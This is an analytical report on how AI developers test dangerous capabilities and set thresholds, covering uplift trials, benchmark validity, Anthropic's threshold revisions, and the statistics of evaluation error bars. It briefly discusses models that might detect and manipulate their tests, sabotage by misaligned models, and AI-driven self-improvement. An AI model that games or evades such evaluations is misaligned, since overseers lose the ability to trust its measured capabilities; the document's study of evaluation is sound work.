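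The laboratory trial offered a rare chance to check expert opinion against an outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12 percent of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it. The forecasters clearly overestimated the novices. It is less clear that they overestimated how much the AI would help, because their forecast implies that novices with AI would succeed 2.25 times as often as those without it, and that ratio is inside the trial's wide interval.

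### Repairing the tests

In AI research, the link between a test and the claims based on it is often weak. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 31 percent compared it with a more realistic setting. The labs' private tests may be better or worse than these academic ones. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists construct validity among the limits of its biology tests, which cover knowledge and experimental design but not every ability that could help in the real world.

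Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to define exactly what they want to measure, including what they will leave out, and to test each ability separately. They also recommend removing irrelevant obstacles, for instance by letting a model retry when its only mistake is the format, and choosing questions that fairly represent the whole activity. An exam written for students without calculators uses convenient numbers, so it does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

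Statistical tools can show when a benchmark mixes several abilities. BenchMIRT, a method from the research institute Ai2, estimates which ability each question depends on. In one safety benchmark, the harmful prompts mostly measured safety. The harmless prompts, which test for needless refusals, were more closely related to general reasoning, so a single average score would mix the two.

For dangerous capabilities, the content of the questions matters too. The research group Epoch AI considers SecureBio's virology test much more informative about real biological risk than two common alternatives. The test, on which Sol far outscored the virologists, targets practical knowledge relevant to creating pathogens, whereas one alternative draws on published general biology and the other on textbook-style facts. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks based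 on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that charts and images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results. This benchmark is closer to laboratory work, though the model still only interprets the data.

Trials that compare people working with and without the AI can narrow the remaining gap. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes trials that test a single bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, from trials that simulate a large part of an attack. A simulation depends less on picking the right bottleneck, but it takes longer and needs enough participants to detect an effect.

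METR proposes running randomised trials about every six months, each with several models, to check whether the quicker benchmarks can still be trusted. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an older biology benchmark. But the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams design novel weapons would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. The proposal works only for models whose weights are not public, because their developers can still tighten safeguards if a later trial finds more danger than the benchmarks did.

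## How are capability thresholds set, and how firm are they?

Whether evaluators rely on scores or expert judgement, they need a line to compare the evidence with, and an AI company sets three. The harm line is the amount of harm it considers intolerable, the capability threshold is the level of ability it thinks would enable that harm, and the indicative threshold is the test result that triggers action. The town with the flood wall would set three similar lines. Its council decides how much flooding it will not tolerate, its engineers work out which water level would cause that much, and a warden orders people out when a gauge upstream reaches a marked height.

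OpenAI's rules for biology set the line for harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches one capability threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. One indicative threshold is a score of 80 percent on a set of 60 questions about laboratory knowledge.

Each step loses some information. A capability threshold leaves out how many people would attempt the harm, what else they would need and how well society could respond. A model with a given skill in biology is more dangerous with a hundred million users than with a thousand, and less dangerous once there is a vaccine, but it stays on the same side of the capability threshold in every case. An indicative threshold also leaves out whatever the test does not cover, and somebody has to pick the number, because the phrase "meaningful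 help" does not determine whether the cutoff should be 70 or 80 percent.

### One result, several baselines

Companies measure uplift against an alternative, called the baseline. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's for cyberattack is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

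These thresholds concern different dangers, but applying all three baselines to one result shows how much the choice of baseline matters. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 similar teams attempt a difficult design task and 60 succeed with a new model.

| What the teams would otherwise have | Successes without the new model | Ratio | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | 20 | 3.0 | 40 |
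| Today's tools without generative AI (Google DeepMind) | 25 | 2.4 | 35 |
| Best AI models of 2023 (Anthropic) | 40 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Best rival model on sale today | 55 | 1.1 | 5 |

If a doubling counted as meaningful help, the model would cross the threshold when measured against OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines, but not against Anthropic's. None of the three thresholds uses the comparison in the last row, but the argument that competitors' models pose much the same risk anyway relies on it.

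Comparing new models with a fixed baseline in the past stops risk from rising gradually unnoticed. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, ten releases that each made attackers 1.3 times as successful would each look like a modest increase, but together they would make attackers almost fourteen times as successful. However, old baselines become harder to reproduce. Active Site could block AI tools for its comparison group, but testers who want to compare a new model with the best models of 2023 need access to those models, and companies retire old models.

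### How much harm is severe?

The harm thresholds differ even more than the baselines. Suppose an evaluation found that a model could help criminals disable hospital systems in an attack that would kill 200 people and cost $3 billion. That finding would be evidence of severe harm under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion, but not under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets it far higher.

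The two lines are at least 20 times apart on deaths and at least 100 times apart on money. They also imply different dollar values per death. The lower line equates 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million per death. The higher line comes to $100 million per death if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion.

Anthropic also uses more than one harm threshold. Its threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions. But in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended that lawmakers define catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53, which OpenAI's second document also addresses. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposal to Congress set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion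 in damage.

Neither company is contradicting itself, since a law may reasonably cover disasters that a company would not consider grounds for halting development, and Anthropic handles legal definitions in separate documents. But an assurance that a model poses no "catastrophic" or "severe" risk means little unless readers know which definition the company applied.

### The safety margin that Anthropic dropped

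The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, included a safety margin much like the buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggested. Anthropic aimed for any model cleared by the tests to need about six times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) to reach the threshold. It also planned to test again after each fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that only just met this margin would still have a margin of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) at the next round of tests.

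Anthropic dropped this margin in October 2024, along with a rule about using 1 percent of compute for elicitation. It said that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say exactly how large the margin should be. Testers now had to match the effort expected of adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change their results.

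Anthropic had a point about the margin, because a margin in compute only helps if testers can predict what a larger model would do. A sixfold margin corresponds to about 8 points if a score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but to about 23 if it rises by 30. The elicitation rule was flawed for a different reason, because it tied the testers' effort to the developer's spending rather than to how much an attacker could spend.

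Still, outsiders can check a promise of a sixfold margin more easily than a promise of informal estimates. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. Some of its tests also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which was probably right for the models of 2024. But a margin is meant to allow for mistakes like weak elicitation, and a rough one, perhaps in points on a test, would have compensated for some of it.

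Early thresholds can also be too strict. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024, the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more evaluation and faster preparation of the stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level first considered, did not call for those safeguards. It had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats.

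### What counts as doubling the pace of research

No threshold in Anthropic's policy has changed as often as the one for automated AI research.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | One level: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
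| April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly in AI capabilities rather than in researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A doubling of the actual pace; a constant or slowing pace does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification, but the two readings differ substantially. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally uses 3 times as much compute each year and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still grows only 3-fold that year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

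Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power to try out their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. In that model:

speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithmic progress)²

Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would thus take a ninefold speed-up in labour. If AI only doubles the productivity of a company's researchers, its algorithmic progress becomes √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. With growth in compute unchanged, its overall progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast. The company would have crossed the threshold on one reading of the February wording, but would be about a fifth of the way there on the reading that Anthropic confirmed in April.

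The July revision dealt with a different ambiguity. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI kept it at the old pace. AI would have doubled the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened, but nobody would observe any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and a steady pace gives no particular reason to expect one. The company added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

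The threshold was hard to apply even though it included a number. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agrees that they posed a low catastrophic risk. In a broader assessment published the same day, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3.

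With an interval that wide, the choice of comparison period could determine the result. Anthropic no longer uses 2018–2024 as the baseline. It now compares progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Progress has to be double both rates, so the faster one determines the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

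The wording of the threshold mattered more than the measurement. The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". On 9 November, Anthropic published its view that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, it determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. Without the words "or expect", the company could have reached the same conclusion in both documents.

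### Are the rules getting weaker?

The February 2026 revision is the easiest to criticise. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which is the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept the higher one. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the company no longer commits to making one.

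Anthropic (2026) gave broader reasons for the rewrite when it released version 3.0. It said that fixed capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", with models clearly close to a threshold but no way to show that they had passed it. It had taken precautions in such cases, but its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to do the same. The company also believed that some of the stronger safeguards in the old policy might be impossible without collective action. It could have defined them to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It had also already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, which cover part of what the affirmative case would have contained.

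Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. They came to see it more favourably, mainly because the new risk reports and safety roadmap make the company more transparent. Another justification they describe is that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since a crossing could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. Under the new rules, a crossing mostly triggers plans and reports. This change may help explain why Anthropic was willing to declare a crossing in November, but it also makes the declaration less consequential.

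In the May 2026 revision, Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel weapons, saying the change would "better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts the new wording as a reasonable main scenario but objects that it covers only AI that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Read literally, it would not cover a model that can't replace a world-leading specialist but lets a team that already has one work ten times as fast. One advantage of the narrower wording is that experts can test it by asking which parts of a specialist's job the model still does badly.

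Mowshowitz expects any leading lab to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects labs to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it is technically below. If he is right, labs use thresholds as prompts for judgement rather than as rules. He would accept looser rules where there is good evidence for them, but he wants much stronger justification for changing them in response to a pending event, because people in a hurry to release a model will find rationalisations.

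The timing of a revision is therefore a better guide than whether it loosens the wording. Anthropic replaced the self-copying threshold in 2024 because its view of the threat had changed. Its removal of the entry-level research threshold looks worse, even if all its stated reasons were sincere, because it was then finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. Anthropic crossed the threshold as worded in July 2026 within about four months, which at least shows that it can be crossed.

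### Should the line be a level of risk?

An alternative is to fix the tolerable risk itself, as a probability and a severity, and derive the other lines from it. Aviation regulators do something similar when they require that a failure able to destroy an airliner be no likelier than about one in a billion flight hours. An AI developer might accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model brings about an attack killing more than 1,000 people. For small probabilities:

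added risk per year ≈ *n* × *s* × Δ*p*

Here *n* is the number of groups that attempt such an attack each year, *s* is the share of them that get past the developer's safeguards, and Δ*p* is how much the model raises each group's chance of success. If ten groups try and the safeguards stop none of them, the model may raise each group's chance by at most 1 in 10,000, which is the capability threshold derived from the tolerable risk. If the safeguards stop nine groups in ten, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000.

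This approach accounts for factors that a capability threshold leaves out, such as the number of attackers and the quality of the safeguards. It would also let a developer compare biological and cyber dangers on one scale. The tolerable level would not have to change whenever tests improve or a company rewrites its threat model, so a government could set it and leave the measurement to specialists.

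Nobody knows the inputs well enough to set the limit precisely. If the number of groups could be anywhere from one to 100, the limit on Δ*p* in the example ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Experiments can't measure changes that small either. To show with 95 percent confidence that a success rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes, whereas Active Site's trial had 153 participants. Aviation regulators can rely on long records of component failures and flights, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks.

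A limit on risk could also make it easier for a company to deceive itself. People who want to release the model would estimate each input, and small, defensible changes to several estimates could bring the calculated risk under the limit. A crude test score is harder to adjust like this.

As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic's August 2026 report breaks the risk from misaligned models into the probability of misalignment, the harm expected if it occurs and the share of that harm that precautions would not prevent. The report structures this as a risk calculation but gives the result only as a word, "low". Mowshowitz accepts the breakdown as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the parts. The law is no more exact about probability. The definition that Anthropic recommends to lawmakers puts a number on the harm but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

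Risk estimates are currently more useful for setting capability thresholds than for making decisions about a particular model. Jackson and colleagues' proposal to build thresholds from explicit probabilities would at least require a company to state how many attackers it assumes. A rough calculation can also show that two thresholds in the same framework allow very different amounts of risk, even if neither estimate is accurate.

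### Which doubts are about facts?

Each line combines questions that evidence could help answer with questions that people have to decide.

| Line | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm line | How many people would a given attack kill? | How many deaths justify halting development, and how do they compare with financial loss? |
| Baseline | What could attackers do with the tools of 2021 or 2023? | Which year's level of danger counts as acceptable? |
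| Capability threshold | Which abilities would let an attacker succeed? | How much help is too much? |
| Indicative threshold | How closely do scores follow the ability? | How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one false all-clear? |
| Tolerable risk | How likely is an attack? | What chance of it may a company impose on people who never agreed to it? |

Sometimes a disagreement about values looks like a disagreement about facts. Let *p* be the probability that a model is over a capability threshold, *L* the cost of a false all-clear and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as over the threshold has the lower expected cost when:

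*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that two executives both put the probability that a model is dangerous at 5 percent. One considers a false all-clear 99 times as bad as a false alarm and would act at anything above 1 percent. The other considers it nine times as bad and would act only above 10 percent. They may argue about the quality of the tests, but better tests would settle the disagreement only by moving the probability below 1 percent or above 10 percent.

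Anthropic acknowledges that companies may not be the right ones to make these choices. Its policy now calls for strong arguments rather than fixed test results, and the company concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Until third parties take on that role, each company decides how strong its own argument has to be.

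## Which uncertainties are large enough to change the decision?

A lab cannot resolve every uncertainty before it decides, but an uncertainty affects the decision only if resolving it could plausibly change what the lab does. The hypothetical example below varies one uncertainty at a time and holds the others fixed.

A model solves 22 of 40 hacking tasks, or 55 percent. The lab's indicative threshold is 60 percent, or 24 tasks, so the model falls two tasks short. Before the test, the lab's experts gave the model a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. They think a dangerous model would reach the threshold 90 percent of the time and a harmless one 30 percent of the time.

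The lab will apply extra safeguards if the chance of danger is above 5 percent. This cut-off is the cost of the safeguards, *C*, divided by the loss they would prevent, *L*, which here is 20 times larger. The lab uses *C* / *L* rather than the two executives' *C* / (*C* + *L*) because it pays for the safeguards even when the danger is real.

### The base result

Imagine 1,000 models like this one. Of the 200 dangerous ones, 180 reach the line and 20 miss it. Of the 800 harmless ones, 240 reach it and 560 miss it. So 580 models miss the line and 20 of those are dangerous, which is 3.4 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

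P(dangerous, given a miss) = P(miss, given dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(miss)

= (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.58 ≈ 3.4 percent

The chance of danger is below 5 percent, so the lab applies no extra safeguards. If the model had reached the line, it would have been 180 in 420, or 43 percent.

Without the test, the lab would apply safeguards, since its starting estimate of 20 percent is above the cut-off. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information as the expected result of the best decision with the information, minus that of the best decision without it. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 20. Without the test, the lab always pays 1. With the test, it pays 1 for the 42 percent of models that reach the line and loses 20 on the 2 percent that are dangerous but miss it, an average of 0.82. The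 test's value of information is therefore 0.18 units, so it is worth running if it costs less than 18 percent of what the safeguards cost.

### One change at a time

Chance alone could have kept the model below the threshold. A model that solves 55 percent of such tasks in the long run would solve 24 or more in about 32 percent of 40-task tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for this model's long-run rate runs from 40 to 69 percent, which includes the threshold. A lab that clears a model only when the whole interval is below the threshold would therefore apply safeguards.

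The chance of danger stays at 3.4 percent despite the wide interval. The experts' figures of 90 and 30 percent describe scores on a 40-task test, so they already allow for lucky and unlucky runs. Raising the chance of danger would count the same uncertainty twice.

Better elicitation has a much larger effect. If new tools let the model solve two more tasks, its score reaches 60 percent and the chance that it is dangerous rises from 3.4 to 43 percent. Better tools would help harmless models too, but even if half of them then reached the line, the chance would still be 31 percent. That five-point gain is small compared with many that testers have achieved in practice.

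The tasks may also be a worse substitute for real hacking than the experts think. If a dangerous model reaches the line only 60 percent of the time, instead of 90 percent, a model that falls short of it still has a 12.5 percent chance of being dangerous. Even a drop to about 85 percent would reverse the decision.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a theoretical model of how such misses arise. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, *u*, and let *r*(*u*) stand for how sensitive the tests are at each point. For a model whose true level *y* is above the threshold *y*\*, the chance that the tests fail to detect the crossing is:

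P(missed) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

Suppose equally sensitive tests cover the whole range between the threshold and the model's true level, and together miss 10 percent of crossings. If the lab had no tests for 60 percent of that range, it would miss about 40 percent of crossings (0.1^0.4). This gap would account for the whole difference between the 90 and 60 percent in the example.

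The threat model may have left out a route to harm altogether. Suppose there is an independent 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous in some way that the tasks don't touch. The chance that it is dangerous by at least one route is then:

1 − (1 − 0.034) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 8.3 percent

An untested route with a probability of only 1.6 percent would be enough to bring the total to 5 percent.

Finally, the lab's leaders might decide that the loss is 50 times the cost of the safeguards rather than 20 times. The cut-off would then fall to 2 percent, and the lab would need safeguards at the original 3.4 percent, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model.

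With the weaker tasks, the untested route or the lower cut-off, the lab would apply safeguards whether or not the model reached the threshold. In each of these cases, the test has no value for this decision, however carefully the lab runs it.

Uncertainties that are too small to change the decision separately can change it together. If dangerous models reach the line 87 percent of the time, the total chance of danger is 4.4 percent. If there is instead a 1 percent chance of danger by an untested route, the total is also 4.4 percent. If both are true, it is 5.4 percent, and the decision reverses.

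### Ten times as many tasks

Now suppose the lab writes 360 more tasks and the model solves 220 of the 400. The score is still 55 percent, but the confidence interval narrows to between 50.1 and 59.8 percent, which just excludes the line. If the model had solved one more task, the interval would include the line.

| Doubt | Change to the example | Chance of danger | Smallest change that reverses the decision | Effect of having 400 tasks |
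|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | None: the interval is 40 to 69 percent | 3.4 percent | Depends on whether the lab requires the whole interval to be below the line | The interval excludes the line |
| Elicitation | Score rises by 5 points | 43 percent | 5 points | None |
| Proxy tasks | Dangerous models reach the line 60 percent of the time, not 90 | 12.5 percent | From 90 to about 85 percent | None |
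| Threat model | 5 percent chance of danger by an untested route | 8.3 percent | 1.6 percent | None |
| Cut-off | 2 percent instead of 5 | 3.4 percent | Just below 3.4 percent | None |

Testing more tasks of the same kind resolves only the uncertainty from sampling error. The same tools would still raise the score by five points, which would now be 20 tasks. One route would still be untested, and the leaders would still have to choose a cut-off.

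The row for proxy tasks needs a qualification, because the 90 percent will rise with a longer test if some of the dangerous models that score below the line do so through bad luck. The longer test will catch more of those models, but not the ones that score below the line because the tasks demand the wrong skills.

### Calculating the interval

The usual method starts with the standard error, the typical distance between a test score and the model's long-run success rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for *n* independent tasks, each either solved or not, with a score of *p*:

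standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model solves 22 of 40 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 15 points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, ten times as many tasks make the interval only about three times narrower.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the central limit theorem are usually too narrow on small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. The method fails completely when a model solves none or all of the tasks. If a model solves none of 40 tasks, for example, the standard error is zero, as if the lab were certain that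 the model could never solve one.

One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which the example uses. With *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a model that solves 22 of 40 tasks, the Wilson interval is (0.598 ± 0.161) / 1.096, or 40 to 69 percent, which is almost the same as the interval from the usual method. For a model that solves none of the 40, the Wilson interval runs from zero to about 9 percent, while the usual method gives an interval of zero width. This difference matters for dangerous capability tests, where a score of zero can be the main evidence that a model is safe.

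If a lab repeated a test many times with fresh tasks and computed a 95 percent confidence interval each time, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true success rate. People often misread this as a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies in the one interval they have. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method, which does give the probability that the true rate lies in a given range. Assuming every success rate was equally likely before the test, a model that solves 22 of 40 tasks has about a 25 percent chance of a true rate above 60 percent. For a model that solves 220 of 400, the chance is about 2 percent.

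Small tests are common because good tasks are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. OpenAI's test of hands-on laboratory knowledge has only 60 questions, so an interval about as wide as the one in the example is realistic.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

A lab can get 400 results more cheaply by running the same 40 tasks ten times each. This helps because a model's results vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero did not remove the variation. Standard deviations exceeded 1.5 points in some cases. On 40 tasks, the same inconsistency would produce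 a standard deviation of about 5 points, or two tasks, which is as much as better elicitation added in the example. A lab that saw such a gain in a single run could not be sure that the new tools had caused it.

Repeated runs cannot show whether the lab happened to pick easy or hard tasks, though. Miller separates the two sources of error. If *V* is the variance between tasks, *W* the average variance between runs of the same task, and *K* the number of runs, then:

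variance of the score = (*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

Repeating the same tasks shrinks only the second term. In Miller's illustration, the tasks range evenly from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Under that assumption, running each of the 40 tasks ten times would narrow the invented lab's interval from about 15 points either way to 10. Even unlimited runs would leave it at about 9, and the line would still fall inside the interval. Running 400 different tasks once each would narrow it to 5.

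*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, and the lab's choice therefore depends on which of the two it wants to know. If only these 40 tasks mattered, ten runs would be enough to put the model below the line, with an interval of roughly 51 to 59 percent. But an attacker will not choose targets from the lab's list, so the wider interval is the relevant one.

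Repeating runs seems to reduce error more in studies that compare two models. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, inconsistency between runs usually causes more error than the choice of questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing the models question by question and averaging over runs cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A lab that compares a model with a fixed threshold can't use this method, because there is no second set of answers to compare with the model's.

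A lab also has to decide how to score repeated attempts. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent all five times. If the attacker in the threat model can keep trying, the 52.9 percent figure is the relevant one. The lab should choose its scoring rule before it sees the results, since the choice can change a score by far more than sampling error does.

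Related tasks cause a different problem. Suppose the lab reached 400 tasks by rewriting each of the original 40 in ten ways. If the model always solved either all ten versions or none, it would still have produced only 40 independent results, and the interval would still be 40 to 69 percent. Miller found a milder form of this in a mathematics test that puts each of 250 problems in ten languages. Allowing for the overlap made the standard error 1.88 times as large on that test, and about three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage. If the lab's 400 tasks overlapped as much as the mathematics problems, its interval would run from about 46 to 64 percent and include the line again.

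*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to report the number of test items, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and any result that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Readers could then check an interval like this one. To work out the chance that a model is dangerous, they would also need to know how often dangerous and harmless models reach the threshold. Better reporting may not change decisions either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a tool for small AI tests and leaves open whether people given sound error bars would still ignore them.

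### Numbers for doubts that may have none

The example simplifies the decision. It treats every miss alike, although a model that solves 23 tasks is surely more worrying than one that solves three. It assumes that danger by the untested route is independent of the test result, but a model that does badly at one kind of attack is probably worse at others too. It also assumes that the safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevented only half, the cut-off would double to 10 percent, and the 5 percent chance of danger by the untested route would no longer justify them.

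The most serious limit is that most of the inputs may have no defensible value. Statistics can describe only one of the five doubts, sampling error. Nobody has a large collection of models already known to be dangerous or harmless, so the experts cannot check the 90 and 30 percent figures against past cases. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of real capability tests will usually be hard to quantify. The 5 percent for an untested route is even harder to defend, because the experts may be unable to describe what they are assigning a probability to.

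Modest disagreement about these inputs can matter more than the evaluation result. Suppose one expert initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10 percent and thinks dangerous models reach the line 95 percent of the time, while another starts at 40 percent and thinks they reach it 60 percent of the time. After the same score of 22 out of 40, the first expert's estimate is 0.8 percent and the second's is 28 percent.

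*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls its uplift estimate a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. It also warns that evaluators who respond to uncertainty by making every assumption too cautious risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

The smallest changes that would reverse the decision are probably the most useful part of such a calculation. Experts who can't estimate the probability of an untested route may still agree that it is above 1.6 percent, which would settle the decision. If they can't agree even on that, a more precise score won't help them.

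## Which uncertainties do the labs' frameworks acknowledge, and which do they leave out?

A company can decide before a test how it will treat a doubtful result, and its safety framework is the natural place to record that decision. For example, it could promise to add ten points to every score because attackers may get more out of the model than its testers did. Such a promise is most useful when the company makes it before seeing the score, because people who know the score and want to release the model will be tempted to interpret any doubt in their own favour.

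For each of the five doubts in the assessment chain, a framework can earn one of four grades:

- Unmentioned: the company does not raise the doubt.
- Mentioned: the company admits the doubt but promises nothing specific about it.
- Rule: the company commits itself to doing something about the doubt, such as testing harder, consulting experts or publishing its reasons.
- Number: the company states how large the doubt is, or how much allowance it makes for it.

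Neither a promise of more research nor a yearly review of the whole document counts as a rule here. A figure inside a threshold does not count as a number, because it defines the threshold, not how well anyone can tell whether a model has crossed it. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement by bringing about a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives an exact fraction but doesn't state how far off its measurement might be.

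| Doubt | Anthropic | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model choice | Rule: must publish its "criteria for determining which catastrophic risks" it assesses | Rule: updates its list "periodically or when we learn significant new information" | Mentioned: "still in the early stages of developing an approach" to manipulation | Rule: keeps assessing "whether there are other risk domains" |
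| Elicitation | Mentioned: AI may gain the "ability to detect and manipulate testing" | Rule: treats results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" | Rule: "elicitation techniques can add uncertainty", so results are a lower bound | Rule: attackers may try harder, "requiring conservatism in the form of evaluations" |
| Proxy tasks | Mentioned: "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on its tests | Rule: tests are "proxies", and must closely track the harm | Rule: uses "additional evidence to validate the findings of evaluations" | Mentioned: "some level of subjective analysis" |
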